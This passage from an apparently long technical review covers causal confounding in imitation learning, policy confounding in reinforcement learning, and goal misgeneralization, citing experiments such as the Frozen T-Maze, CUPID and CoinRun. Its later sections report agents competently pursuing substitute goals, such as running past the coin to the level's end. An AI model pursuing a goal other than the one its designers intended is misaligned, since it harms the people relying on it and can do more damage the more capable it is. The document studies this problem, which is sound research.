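The probability has risen from 1/5 to 1/3, although the lever failed to pay. The correct calculation treats the pull as an intervention and counts only the result:

P(lever 1 is special) = ¼ / (¼ + 4 × ¾) = 1/13.

The cloned policy therefore tends to repeat its first choice. In *Causal confounds in sequential decision making*, Swamy (2022) calls this the latching effect and gives the example of a car that starts a turn and then keeps driving in circles.

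One remedy is to let the imitator act during training, so it learns from histories that include its own actions. Swamy recommends comparing these runs with the expert's. Vuorio and colleagues instead use the imitator's exploration to learn how outcomes depend on the hidden variable, then infer that variable in the expert's recordings. Neither method requires asking the expert for more answers.

Persistent noise causes a different problem. Swamy's example is a pilot who tries to fly a quadcopter straight in a steady wind. Suppose the pilot always steers to cancel the craft's whole offset from its line, and a gust adds the same random amount u to the recorded offset and the recorded action:

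offset = z + u, action = −offset + u,

where z is the offset from before the gust. If z and u are independent and vary equally, the line that best fits the recordings is action = −0.5 × offset. The clone corrects only half as strongly as the pilot, and more recordings will not change this.

The solution is to use z as an **instrument**, a variable that affects the input but is independent of the noise. When z is larger by 1, the offset is larger by 1 on average and the action is lower by 1, which gives the pilot's true rule, action = −offset. In a sequence of decisions, the past can serve as the instrument. Shao and colleagues assume that noise adds to the expert's action and that noise from k steps ago is independent of the noise now. They then look for a policy π that satisfies

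E[aₜ − π(hₜ) | hₜ₋ₖ] = 0,

where aₜ is the recorded action and hₜ is the history up to time t. In words, the policy's errors must average to zero for any given history up to k steps ago. The longer the noise lasts, the further back the instrument has to lie and the less it says about the present.

The two kinds of confounder need different remedies because using the history helps with one and hurts with the other. The history helps a car infer the ice that the expert knew about. But if a policy uses the history to infer the current gust, it will copy the gust's effect on the pilot's actions as if the pilot had intended it. An instrument removes the gust's effect, but it cannot supply a forecast. Some problems contain both kinds of confounder, such as the airline pricing that Shao and colleagues imitate. The experts know about seasonal demand that the data omit, but they don't know about the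 fluctuating operating costs that disturb the prices. Shao and colleagues therefore use the full history as the policy's input and only the older part as the instrument.

### Recording where the expert looks

A person watching a game usually ignores a symbol in the corner, and an eye tracker can record this. Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues (2025), in *GABRIL*, use gaze to guide a network during training. They turn each gaze position into a soft spot on the image, add fainter spots for the moments just before and after, and train the network to minimise

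imitation error + λ × mismatch between gaze map and activity map.

The activity map shows how strongly the last image-processing layer responds to each part of the image, and λ sets the weight of the gaze term. The finished policy does not need an eye tracker.

Banayeeanzade and colleagues recorded 1,160 minutes of people playing 15 Atari games and 71 minutes of simulated driving. Gaze raised the Atari scores by an average of 27.1% over ordinary cloning when a symbol showed the previous action, and by 13.0% without the symbol. Gaze recovered only part of the score lost to the symbol. In Q*bert, the symbol cut the cloned policy's score from 8,646 to 3,597, and gaze raised it to 5,840. In UpNDown and RoadRunner, gaze made almost no difference when the symbol was present. Gaze improved the driving score by about 8%, both on routes from the demonstrations and on new ones.

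The method assumes that misleading details do not attract the expert's gaze, so a driver who often glanced at the dashboard would weaken it. It also distinguishes details only by their position in an image. Banayeeanzade and colleagues say it does not address the copycat problem, in which an imitator infers its previous action from a series of observations and repeats it.

### The robot and the white bookshelf

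Another approach is to change the demonstrations. In *CUPID* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2025), a robot arm had to pull a book from a shelf horizontally if the book stood alone, but vertically if another book lay on top, so that the upper book would not fall. Agia's dissertation, *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), also presents the experiment.

| Scene | Background | Correct pull | Demonstrations |
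|---|---|---|---|
| Book alone | White | Horizontal | 60 |
| Another book on top | White | Vertical | 20 |
| Another book on top | Dark | Vertical | 40 |

The two pulls are equally common overall, but 75% of the demonstrations with a white background show the horizontal one. In tests with a white background, the robot succeeded in 11 of 25 attempts (44%). It often pulled horizontally even when a book was on top.

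All 120 demonstrations were successful, so a check for errors would have found nothing to remove. Agia and colleagues instead estimated how each demonstration affected the robot's success. They ran the trained policy 25 times and marked each run +1 for success or −1 for failure. They then used influence functions to estimate how much each demonstration had pushed the policy towards each action in these runs. Influence functions estimate the effect of giving one training example slightly more weight, without retraining the policy. To score each demonstration, they multiplied its effect on each action by the run's +1 or −1 and added the results. Horizontal pulls against a white background scored badly because they had pushed the policy towards actions it took in failed runs. After the researchers removed the lowest-scoring half of the demonstrations and retrained the policy, success rose to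 84%.

A competing method learned to tell successful runs from failed ones by their images. It appeared to rely on the book on top, which was present in the failures, rather than on the background. Removing demonstrations on that basis can strengthen the correlation. Another method favoured consistent movements, which here were the horizontal pulls, and it barely improved performance.

Each policy was tested 25 times, and successes rose from 11 to 21, so the exact size of the gain is uncertain. The approach also relied on the 20 demonstrations with a white background and a book on top. Without them, the background would have perfectly predicted the correct pull, and no selection of the remaining demonstrations could have separated the two.

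### How much extra information each remedy needs

Two other methods try to avoid asking people for more input. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) works from recordings alone, but its designers had to know beforehand that the previous action was the misleading cue. *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues, 2023) identifies misleading inputs by varying each run's starting state. This method needs no expert queries, rewards or causal graph, but someone must be able to set the starting state, and the inputs must already separate causes from nuisance variables.

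| Remedy | Extra information from people | Other requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Graph search with expert queries | Fewer than 20 to about 140 answers in two simple tasks | Trial runs, separable inputs |
| Graph search with returns | A way to score each run | Tens to 1,000 trial runs, separable inputs |
| Copycat method | Knowledge of which cue misleads | None beyond the recordings |
| Varied starting states | None after the demonstrations | Control of the starting state, separable inputs |
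| Past as instrument | An estimate of how long the noise lasts | Noise that adds to the action |
| Gaze | Eye tracking during demonstrations | Gaze that ignores misleading details |
| Removing demonstrations | A success or failure mark for 25 runs | Some demonstrations that break the correlation |
| Online corrections | About two hours of takeovers | A pretrained policy |

The figure for online corrections comes from a real socket-insertion task, in which Guo and colleagues raised success from 10.0% to 53.3%. Retraining the whole policy on two hours of human takeovers reached only 20.0%, so the benefit depends on both the amount of human help and how a method uses it. Methods that use gaze may also need less recording than the table suggests. In two Atari games, Banayeeanzade and colleagues still got reasonable results with only 20% of the gaze data.

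Marking 25 runs as successes or failures takes far less effort than 1,160 minutes of eye tracking, but the marks are useful only if the robot fails some of the runs. At a 44% success rate, about 14 of the 25 would fail. That is acceptable when a failure means a fallen book, but not when it means a car hitting a pedestrian. De Haan and colleagues point out a similar limit on expert queries, since nobody can put a human driver into every dangerous situation that a half-trained imitator might reach.

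## Maze agents misled by their own habits

An agent that learns from rewards produces its own experience, unlike a cloned driver. But as the agent improves, it tends to repeat the same few routes, so its training data contain less and less of anything else. Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek show in *Bad Habits* (2023) that the agent may then learn a rule that works only on those routes. They call this **policy confounding**, because the agent's policy is the confounder.

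### One path for each colour

The main example is the Frozen T-Maze, a small grid with a start on the left and two goals, one green and one purple, on the right. At the start, the agent receives a green or purple signal. Its reward is 1 for reaching the goal of that colour, -1 for reaching the other, and -0.1 for every step. The agent always observes its location but observes the signal only at the start, so its input includes its recent observations as well as the current one.

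Early in training, the agent has to use the signal to choose a goal. Suppose it then settles on the upper path after a green signal and the lower path after a purple one. From the first move on, its location reveals the signal's colour. The rule "on the upper path, go to the green goal" now earns the same reward as a rule that checks the signal, so the agent no longer gets extra reward for checking.

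Suau and colleagues trained agents in this maze and tested them in a version with ice in the middle that made agents slip from one path to the other. An agent that received a green signal and slipped to the lower path would then head for the purple goal. The agents' average return fell in the icy maze, although their input still included the signal.

To confirm that the agents were ignoring the signal, the researchers gave the network the same observations twice, once with the true colour and once with the other colour, and measured how much its action probabilities changed. After 10,000 training steps, the colour strongly influenced these probabilities in the top right square, so the agents had learned to use the signal late in the maze. By 100,000 steps, this influence had disappeared, while the influence at the start had grown.

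An agent could already cross from one path to the other in the original maze without ice, but a trained agent never did. Suau and colleagues call the ability to cope with such cases out-of-trajectory generalization. They give the example of an office robot that fetches either coffee or photocopies. Its usual route to the coffee machine avoids the printer room, so it learns to treat being in the printer room as a sign that somebody wants copies. When the usual corridor is blocked and the robot goes through the printer room to get coffee, it brings back copies instead.

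### Markov in general and Markov under one policy

In the T-Maze, the full state is the agent's history of locations, signals and actions, since the present observation usually lacks the colour. A representation Φ keeps some of these variables and drops the others. It is Markov if, for any two states s and u with the same description, every action a and every possible next description z,

R(s, a) = R(u, a) and Pr(Φ(s′) = z | s, a) = Pr(Φ(u′) = z | u, a),

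where R is the reward, and s′ and u′ are the states that follow s and u. This is the strictest of the merging conditions discussed earlier. The initial signal and the current location together satisfy it, and the representation stops being Markov if either is missing.

A representation is **π-Markov** if these equations hold for the states that a policy π visits and the actions it takes there, even if they fail elsewhere. For the policy with one path per colour, location alone is π-Markov after the first move. For a policy that never moves, even the empty representation is π-Markov, because the agent is always in the same place and receives the same reward.

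Policy confounding is present when, for some state and action,

R^π(Φ(s), a) ≠ R^π(do(Φ(s)), a) or Pr^π(Φ(s′) | Φ(s), a) ≠ Pr^π(Φ(s′) | do(Φ(s)), a).

The left side of each inequality covers only the states that the policy visits. On the right, do(Φ(s)) sets the variables in the description to given values and allows every state that fits them, including those the policy never reaches. Suppose the description includes only the agent's location, and the agent has reached the green goal. On the left, the reward is +1 because this policy goes there only after a green signal. On the right, the reward can be +1 or −1, and it would average 0 if an experimenter placed the agent there and chose the signal by coin toss.

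Suau and colleagues prove that if a π-Markov representation needs only some of the variables in a minimal Markov one, then the policy has confounded it. Without confounding, the equations that make it π-Markov would hold in every state, not just in those the policy visits. The smaller representation would then be Markov in general, so the larger one would not be minimal.

*Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal* (2024) argues that when an agent learns from its own interaction, the probabilities it observes normally match the effects of intervening, because it has observed the causes of its own decisions. The T-Maze agent did observe the colour that determined its first move, but its own actions confound its learning when its network drops that colour from the representation.

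### Why good policies create these correlations

If the agent moves at random, its location is unrelated to the colour. A good policy has to choose actions based on the colour, and those actions determine where the agent is later. Its position therefore comes to indicate the colour, more reliably as the agent follows the policy more consistently. A good policy doesn't always have this effect. If both routes shared the same squares until the final turn, the agent would have to remember the colour until then.

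Suau and colleagues note that the habit of ignoring redundant variables saves memory, computation and data, and does no harm as long as the agent stays on its usual routes.

A policy can also make an irrelevant variable informative. In the Watch the Time example, an agent that observes its location and a clock has to reach a goal while avoiding penalty squares. The clock has no effect on the rewards. But if the agent always starts in the same place and takes the same route, its location can be predicted exactly from the time. It can then choose every move by the clock and ignore its location. After a single delay, all its later moves would be mistimed.

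### Keeping the experience varied

Suau and colleagues compared two learning methods in three small grid worlds. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) learns from experience that its current policy has just collected. A deep Q-network (DQN) estimates action values and trains on a **replay buffer**, a store of past experience that includes moves made under older policies.

The second grid world, Key2Door, is a corridor with a key at the beginning and a door at the end. The agent observes its location but not whether it has the key. In training it starts beside the key, so an agent near the door always has the key. In the test it starts near the door without the key. In the third grid world, Diversion, the agent observes its row and column, which is its full state. Its preferred route stays in the top row, so it can learn to ignore the row. In the test, a diversion sign forces it into the bottom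 row. Diversion shows that policy confounding does not require hidden information.

In all three worlds, PPO's test return rose, then fell as the agent committed to one route. DQN stayed optimal in both the training and test versions long after it found the best policy. These results are averages over ten runs.

DQN's advantage depended on the size of its buffer. It did well in the icy maze when the buffer held 100,000 experiences, but its test return fell when the buffer held only 10,000. The buffer discards its oldest contents first, and in these runs DQN stopped exploring after 20,000 steps. The small buffer had lost all its exploratory experience by step 30,000, while the large one kept all of it until step 100,000. If training continues long enough, a large buffer may only postpone the problem.

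Adding random actions also helped in two of the three worlds. In the Frozen T-Maze, PPO's test return no longer fell when random actions replaced 20% of its choices. DQN with the small buffer also recovered when it kept taking random actions 10% of the time. Similar measures helped in Diversion but not in Key2Door, probably because a few random moves can push the T-Maze agent onto the other path, whereas the Key2Door agent would have to travel most of the corridor without picking up a key that lies beside its starting square.

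Adding more noise is not always an option, because random actions can be dangerous outside a simulator, and enough of them can change which policy is best. For example, an agent that sometimes moves at random should stay further from a cliff edge than one that doesn't.

### The key at location 6

Suau (2025), in *Breaking Habits*, looks for a remedy in the learning rule. PPO belongs to a family of policy-gradient methods, which adjust the probability of each action the agent has tried:

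adjustment ∝ weight × ∇ log π(a | s).

The gradient ∇ log π(a | s) is the direction of change that makes action a more likely in state s. A positive weight moves the policy in that direction and a negative weight moves it the other way. The weight can be the action value Q(s, a), here for an agent that keeps to its current policy. More often it is the **advantage**,

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s),

where V(s) is the return the agent expects in that state on average. Designers normally use advantages because they make the updates less erratic. Suau's claim is that advantages also weaken habits.

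The worked example is a version of Key2Door in which the agent observes whether it has the key. The agent starts at location 2, near the key, and can move left or right. Moving right from location 6 takes it to the door and ends the run, with a reward of 1 if it has the key and 0 otherwise. Every other step gives a reward of −0.01. Suppose the agent's representation contains only its location. Location 6 then has a single value, averaged over visits with and without the key.

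Under a random policy, the agent has the key in 83.2% of its visits to location 6, since even random moves usually reach the nearby key first. With the key, moving right is worth 1 and moving left 0.662. Without it, moving right is worth 0 and moving left 0.038. The random policy chooses each direction half of the time, so the average values are

with the key: 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.662 = 0.831,

without the key: 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.038 = 0.019,

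location 6 overall: 0.832 × 0.831 + 0.168 × 0.019 ≈ 0.695.

The advantage of moving right is therefore 1 − 0.695 = 0.305 with the key and 0 − 0.695 = −0.695 without it. The table compares these figures with those for a policy that chooses the best action 90% of the time.

| Situation and move at location 6 | Action value, random policy | Advantage, random policy | Action value, 90% optimal | Advantage, 90% optimal |
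|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key, right | 1 | 0.305 | 1 | 0.006 |
| Key, left | 0.662 | −0.033 | 0.950 | −0.044 |
| No key, right | 0 | −0.695 | 0 | −0.994 |
| No key, left | 0.038 | −0.657 | 0.759 | −0.235 |

If the weights are action values, moving right without the key has a weight of 0, so this mistake does not change the policy. Moving right with the key has a weight of 1 and happens far more often. These updates strongly and repeatedly push the network towards going right at location 6, so it can easily learn to do so without checking for the key.

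With advantages, the mistake counts more than twice as much as the success under the random policy, and more than 150 times as much under the 90% optimal policy. Moving left, the correct move without the key, also has a negative advantage, because the value of location 6 mostly reflects visits with the key. But moving right has a more negative advantage, so over many samples the policy still shifts towards moving left.

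Suau proves that the advantage of a state and action under a representation Φ equals

(1 − P) × (Q(s, a) − Q̄),

where P is the probability of that state and action given the description, and Q̄ is the average action value of the other combinations that share the description. For moving right with the key, P is 0.832 × 0.5 = 0.416 under the random policy, and the formula gives 0.584 × 0.523 ≈ 0.305. Under the better policy it gives roughly 0.10 × 0.06 = 0.006. Suau emphasises the first factor, which reduces the weight of common combinations. The second factor shrinks even more in this example, since a good policy soon corrects an unnecessary step to the left.

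Subtracting V does not change the average update, so with unlimited samples, action values and advantages would lead to the same policy. But training uses small batches. Under the 90% optimal policy, the agent lacks the key in less than 0.1% of its visits to location 6, so most batches contain no such case. These batches keep pushing the policy towards whatever the agent just did if the weights are action values, but hardly change it if the weights are advantages.

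Suau tested this in the same three grid worlds with PPO and with REINFORCE, a simpler policy-gradient method. Agents trained on action values did badly when forced off their usual routes, while agents trained on advantages did well in both versions of each world. In the Frozen T-Maze, the advantage-trained agents kept using the colour signal throughout the maze. They also continued to take varied paths, so they may have done well partly because location and colour never became very strongly correlated.

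### Why normalising removes the benefit

The PPO agents in *Bad Habits* failed even though they used advantages. Suau suspects that this was because most PPO programs normalise the advantages in each batch, subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation. In an invented batch of ten moves at location 6, all made with the key, nine go right (advantage 0.006) and one goes left (−0.044). After normalising, the weights are 0.33 and −3. If the tenth move instead goes right without the key (−0.994), the normalised weights are the same. Normalising therefore gives a trivial detour as much weight as a failed run, and it multiplies the weight of the routine successes by more than fifty.

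In Key2Door, PPO with normalised advantages failed the test that PPO with unnormalised advantages passed. Larger batches helped agents trained on action values in Key2Door and Diversion but had little effect in the Frozen T-Maze.

Suau does not claim that advantages guarantee a sound representation. The proof assumes that the action values come from the full state, as they do when the agent averages actual returns. If a network estimates those values from the same reduced description, the formula no longer holds as stated. All three test worlds are small, and Suau and colleagues designed them to produce policy confounding, so the results do not show how much advantages would help in a larger environment.

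### Timers and memorised moves in video games

*Bad Habits* cites several earlier studies of larger environments as evidence of policy confounding. In one of these, Song, Jiang and colleagues (2019) trained agents on 47 levels of Sonic the Hedgehog, where the reward comes from moving right (*Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning*). Maps of the pixels that influenced the agent's choices highlighted the timer in the corner of the screen. An agent that received only the scoreboard, which includes the timer, still reached the training target of 5,000. It could not see enemies or gaps, so it presumably learned what to do at each moment, as in Watch the Time.

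Song and colleagues call it **observational overfitting** when an agent relies on features of its observations that are irrelevant to how the environment works. When they covered the scoreboard with a black rectangle during training, the average score on unseen levels rose from 1,052 to 1,141 for one type of network and from 1,130 to 1,250 for another. The scoreboard therefore hurt performance on new levels, though it was only one of several possible causes of poor performance.

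The timer fits the definition of policy confounding because it indicates the character's position only if the agent keeps to the same route and pace. The agents also responded to clouds and background textures, but the game itself makes these scroll as the character moves. The test used new levels instead of new routes through familiar ones, so it does not isolate the effect of the agent's habits.

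Song and colleagues studied the problem in a simpler setting, a linear control task in which each observation contained the state twice. One copy, of 100 numbers, had the same form in every level, while the other, of 1,000 numbers, was scrambled differently in each. With a single training level, a policy can perform equally well using either copy or any mixture of the two, but only the first copy is useful in other levels. The gap between training and test performance grew roughly with the square root of the size of the scrambled copy, so four times as many distracting numbers would about double the gap. Adding layers to the policy reduced the gap, even though they did not let it represent any new rules.

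Memorising a sequence of actions is a more extreme habit. Many Atari games always respond identically to the same sequence of moves. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) tested the Brute, a program that searches for a high-scoring sequence and replays it. The paper then introduced **sticky actions**, which give the game a 25% chance at each step of repeating the previous action instead of carrying out the new one.

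| Game | Brute, no noise | Brute, sticky actions | DQN, no noise | DQN, sticky actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |

The Brute was built to exploit repetition, so its collapse shows that the games can be played this way, not that ordinary agents learn to do so. DQN's steady scores are also weaker evidence than they appear, because Machado and colleagues trained it separately under each condition. The scores therefore don't show how an agent trained without noise would cope with noise later. In an earlier experiment by Hausknecht and Stone, which Machado and colleagues reproduce, an agent that had memorised its moves did much worse under mild noise, while one trained with noise was more robust but scored lower in the predictable games.

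### Taking over from another agent

In *Can Agents Run Relay Race with Strangers?*, Lan, Zhang and Hsieh (2023) tested simulated robots by starting each agent in the middle of another successful agent's run. In the Humanoid task, where a two-legged robot has to run without falling, PPO agents failed in 3.9% of ordinary tests but in 81.6% of takeovers from other PPO agents. The failure rate for agents trained with soft actor-critic (SAC), which rewards varied behaviour, rose from 0.9% to 38.0%. Each agent had its own way of holding its body and often fell when it started from another's posture. The four-legged Ant robot was much less affected, with failure rates of 10% or lower in every pairing.

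Their remedy is to start some training runs from situations the agent reached earlier in training. The agent picks the one with the lowest current estimated return from five promising old situations. For SAC agents taking over from other SAC agents in the Humanoid task, this reduced failures from 38.0% to 5.8% without lowering ordinary performance or requiring more training steps. Picking an old situation at random reduced failures only to 19.7%. Like a large replay buffer, this method preserves variety from earlier policies, but it also trains the current policy starting from the old situations.

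An agent's predictions can also become unreliable away from its usual behaviour. MuZero learns to predict rewards and plans with those predictions. In *What model does MuZero learn?*, He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) found that its predictions were less accurate for action sequences it was unlikely to take. When they removed the search's preference for the agent's usual actions, planning with the learned model failed completely in the games Lunar Lander and Breakout. That preference normally keeps the search where MuZero's predictions are better, but it also makes a very different policy harder to discover.

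*Breaking Habits* lists the robot and MuZero studies as evidence of policy confounding, but neither study tested whether the agent had stopped using a relevant variable, as the colour-flipping test did in the T-Maze. The agents may instead have had too little practice in unfamiliar situations.

Varying an agent's own behaviour cannot remove a correlation that the environment produces. In Pong, the computer opponent moves its paddle up or down to follow the ball, so the paddle's height indicates the ball's height whatever the agent does. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) describes earlier work in which agents relied on the opponent's paddle and did worse when researchers hid it or changed how it moved.

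Blüml and colleagues tested agents on simplified versions of 15 Atari games, including one of Freeway in which all the cars stand still. All the agents had trained with sticky actions, which add noise to the agent's own moves. Even IMPALA, the most robust of the standard agents, lost more than half its performance in ten games, whereas human players improved in thirteen. One simplified version of Pong makes the opponent stand still while the ball travels towards the agent. Training with that version could break the link between the opponent's paddle and the ball, which no amount of noise in the agent's moves would do.

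## The game agent that ran past the coin

In Pong, the link between paddle and ball was part of the game, but researchers have also deliberately built such links into training levels to find out what an agent learns from them.

### A coin at the end of every level

In the platform game CoinRun, the character starts at the far left of a level and has to reach a coin while avoiding monsters, saws and lava. Only the coin gives a reward. In *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Koch, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent with PPO for 200 million steps on 100,000 computer-generated levels, all with the coin at the far right. They then tested it on levels with the coin in a random, reachable place. The agent still avoided the obstacles, but it ran to the end of the level and picked up the coin only if it happened to bump into it.

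*CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023) repeated the experiment with 50,000 test levels. The agent got the coin in 59.13% of them and missed it in about 41%, including levels where it died or got stuck. That success rate means little by itself, because a script that only moved or jumped to the right got the coin in 55.50%. With so many levels, the 3.6-point difference is not due to chance, but the agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava could explain it. In one level, the agent left the coin behind and kept jumping against the right-hand wall.

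The agent was rewarded for touching the coin. Suppose it had been rewarded for reaching the end of the level instead. In every training level it would have earned either reward at the same moment, so a policy has the same return under both. As with the lamp and the dock, more levels of this kind would not favor going to the coin over going to the end. Koch and colleagues suspect that the agent learned to go to the end because "move right" is a very simple rule in terms of actions, whereas going to the coin requires finding it on the screen first.

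They then trained more agents with the coin in a random place in 2%, 3%, 6% or 11% of levels. The larger this share, the less often the agent reached the end of a test level without getting the coin. In a comment on *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures* (jbkjr and Langosco, 2021), which presented the results, adamShimi read the chart as showing that 2% was enough to cut these failures to a third. adamShimi also noticed that agents died or got stuck more often when the coin was randomly placed in more of their training levels. The coin does not have to move far during training, either. In a replication in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), agents trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level could handle coins anywhere in the test levels.

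### Cheese, gems and keys

Koch and colleagues found similar behaviour in three maze tasks. In one, the agent had to reach a piece of cheese that was always in the upper right corner during training. When they moved the cheese, the agent still went to the corner.

In another maze, the agent learned to reach a yellow object that was placed at random, so it could not rely on position. It then had to choose between a yellow object of a different shape and a red object of the original shape. It went to the yellow one in 89% of 102 tests. Nothing in its training made this choice wrong, so it would be a mistake only if the designer had cared about shape.

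In the third task, the agent collected keys and used them to open chests. Each key opened one chest, and the agent was rewarded only for opening chests. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so picking up every key was a good policy. The test mazes had twice as many keys as chests. There, the agent made detours to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless and collecting them delayed its reward. Sometimes it got stuck trying to reach the keys in its inventory, which the game displays in a corner of the screen.

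### Skill without the intended goal

An agent can fail in a new situation because its skills no longer work there. Langosco, Koch and colleagues, in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate this with a CoinRun agent whose view they distorted by changing the contrast. The agent that ran past the coin, however, could see and move as well as before. Its failure is an example of **goal misgeneralization**, which occurs when an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue a goal other than the one its designers trained it for.

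Goal misgeneralization requires training varied enough to produce general skills, and a substitute goal that matches the reward in training but not in use. It can occur even when the reward is correct, as it was in CoinRun. This distinguishes it from the problem of a badly written reward, where the agent scores well while doing something its designer did not intend. Koch and colleagues consider it potentially more dangerous than a loss of skill, because an incompetent agent causes only accidents, while an agent that competently pursues the wrong goal can do more harm the more capable it is.

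### Is "goal" the right word?

Koch and colleagues use "goal" in a weak sense taken from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. A system has a goal if describing it as pursuing that goal helps predict what it does, whether or not anything inside the system represents the goal. A sceptic can reply that "go right and jump over things" predicts the CoinRun agent's behaviour just as well as "get to the end of the level", without mentioning a goal.

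One of their tests supports the sceptic. The agent's network has two outputs: an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which estimates the return and is used only in training. The critic gave a high value to reaching the end wall, but when the researchers made that wall permeable, the agent kept moving right in all 114 runs. The goal "reach the end wall" therefore described the critic better than it described the agent's behaviour.

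*Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) traces the preference for yellow partly to the way the image encodes colour, as separate red, green and blue values. Yellow combines red and green, so a network that detects its target from the green values will detect a yellow object of any shape and miss a red one. The preference can also change when the same program is rerun with a different random seed, the number that determines the chance events in training, so saying that the agent values yellow things is an overstatement.

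Langosco and colleagues tried to make the question precise by comparing two probabilities for a recorded path τ:

p_agt(τ), the probability of the path if the system is pursuing some goal,

p_dev(τ), the probability of the path if it is a "device" that follows a fixed table from observations to actions.

In their grid world, p_agt averages over every square the agent could be heading for and allows for some random moves. If p_agt is larger, the goal is the better explanation. But the result depends on which devices are compared, and theirs observe only the type of square in front of them. A device that could also tell left from right might reproduce much of the CoinRun agent's behaviour. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) makes this objection to behavioural measures in general, since their results depend on the researcher's assumptions about goals and agents. It also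 objects to searching for goals inside a network, because someone still has to decide what the internal states mean.

Behaviour alone also cannot show whether an agent registers an object and ignores it or never registers it. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) therefore proposes judging agents partly by how they represent the situation internally.

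### What the networks represented

The evidence about how the CoinRun agent represents the coin is mixed. Earlier researchers had examined a network trained on the ordinary game and found a feature that seemed to detect coins. jbkjr and Langosco applied the same tools to levels where the coin had been moved. Several features now responded to coins, but also to saws or coloured ground, and the critic generally no longer gave coins positive value. During one test run, the critic's value estimate rose far more as the agent approached the right wall than when it reached the coin. Jacob Hilton, who worked on the earlier study, pointed out in a comment that the network had been trained on a slightly different version of the game, so the coin's position was not the only change.

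Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, suggest that their CoinRun agent did not represent the coin at all. If so, it could not have preferred the end of the level to the coin, because such a preference requires representing both. They studied agents that could ask a supervisor for help in unfamiliar situations. Help consistently improved performance, but agents that used their internal state to decide when to ask did so only after they had already made mistakes.

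In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) examined a version of the maze agent trained with the cheese anywhere in the five-by-five region at the top right. In about 5,000 mazes where the agent reached a fork between the cheese and the top-right corner, it went to the cheese 71.4% of the time, so it had not simply learned to go to the corner.

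Halfway through the network, its activity forms 128 grids of 16 × 16 numbers, called channels. Eleven of them had high values at the location of the cheese. To test whether these channels influenced the agent's choices, Mini and colleagues replaced their values with values from another maze. The agent's most likely move at the fork changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, but in only 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore affected behaviour mainly through the position of the cheese.

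The researchers could often redirect the agent by changing one number out of 32,768. They raised a value in one of these channels, and the agent walked to the corresponding part of the maze instead of to the real cheese. The average probability per step of moving directly towards the chosen square was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all eleven. At these rates, the chance of walking directly towards the square for ten steps would be about 1.3% and 2.6%. Moving the real cheese redirected the agent more reliably than either edit, so the network must have other ways of tracking the cheese. The edits worked less well for squares far from the route to the top right corner.

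These experiments answer part of the sceptic's objection. The network contained a movable marker for the cheese's location, and the agent could find its way through the maze to wherever the marker was. But the agent sometimes went to the corner instead, and a visual effect helped to determine which it chose. The straight-line distance to the cheese predicted the agent's choice even after Mini and colleagues accounted for the number of steps to reach it. An agent that considered only the length of the route would not be drawn to cheese just because it was close by on the other side of a wall. The descriptions "it responds to visible cheese" and "it has the goal of reaching cheese" are therefore both partly right.

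### Predicting what an agent will pursue

Mini and colleagues predicted the agent's choice with 82.4% accuracy from three distances in the maze, two from the fork to the cheese and one from the cheese to the corner. Always guessing "cheese" gave 71.4%. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) attempt the harder task of predicting an agent's preferences from its training history.

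They trained 108 agents to reach objects of a particular colour and shape in small mazes. Twelve agents had one target, and the other 96 learned a first target and then a second. Each agent then faced all 276 pairs of 24 objects, some with colours or shapes it had never met, for 100 runs per pair. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent and modelled the choice between objects A and B as

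P(A rather than B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score(A) − score(B))).

If A scores one point more than B, and B one point more than C, the agent should choose A over B 73% of the time and A over C 88% of the time. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted the more popular object in 89.73% of the remaining pairs. The agents' choices were therefore fairly consistent, although they had never faced two targets at once during training. This makes "preference" a useful description, but an agent drawn to certain shapes and colours would also produce consistent scores.

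Shape mattered more than colour for these agents, the reverse of what Koch and colleagues found. How the colours were encoded may explain some of the difference. Together, the two results give little reason to expect a general rule about which feature matters more.

Agents also kept some attraction to features of their first target after training on the second. If both targets were red, for example, the attraction to red grew stronger and the agent learned less about the second target's shape. A new feature adds little to the agent's predictions when another feature already predicts the reward, so reversing the order of training could change the final preferences.

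Brown and Young's method of prediction describes each agent by a few numbers that determine its preferences, and simulates how training would change them. For a single target g, the simulation adjusts the numbers to increase

J = P(reach g) + τ × entropy,

where the entropy term rewards some uncertainty about the outcome and τ sets its weight, which allows for agents that never become perfectly reliable. With distractor objects added, the data covered 298 agents. The method fitted their preferences well and also worked for types of training sequence that it had not been fitted to. All of this took place in 8 × 8 mazes, with objects that differed in only two respects.

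### Finding the levels that separate the goals

Including a few levels with a moved coin helped in CoinRun, but ordinary training may give rare levels too little weight. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) show why in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. Suppose an agent is rewarded for reaching cheese in a maze, returns lie between 0 and 1, and the cheese is in the corner in all but 1% of training mazes. A policy that always goes to the corner has an average return at most 0.01 below the best possible. If training stops once the average return is within 0.01 of the best, it may stop at this policy, which fails in every maze where the cheese is elsewhere.

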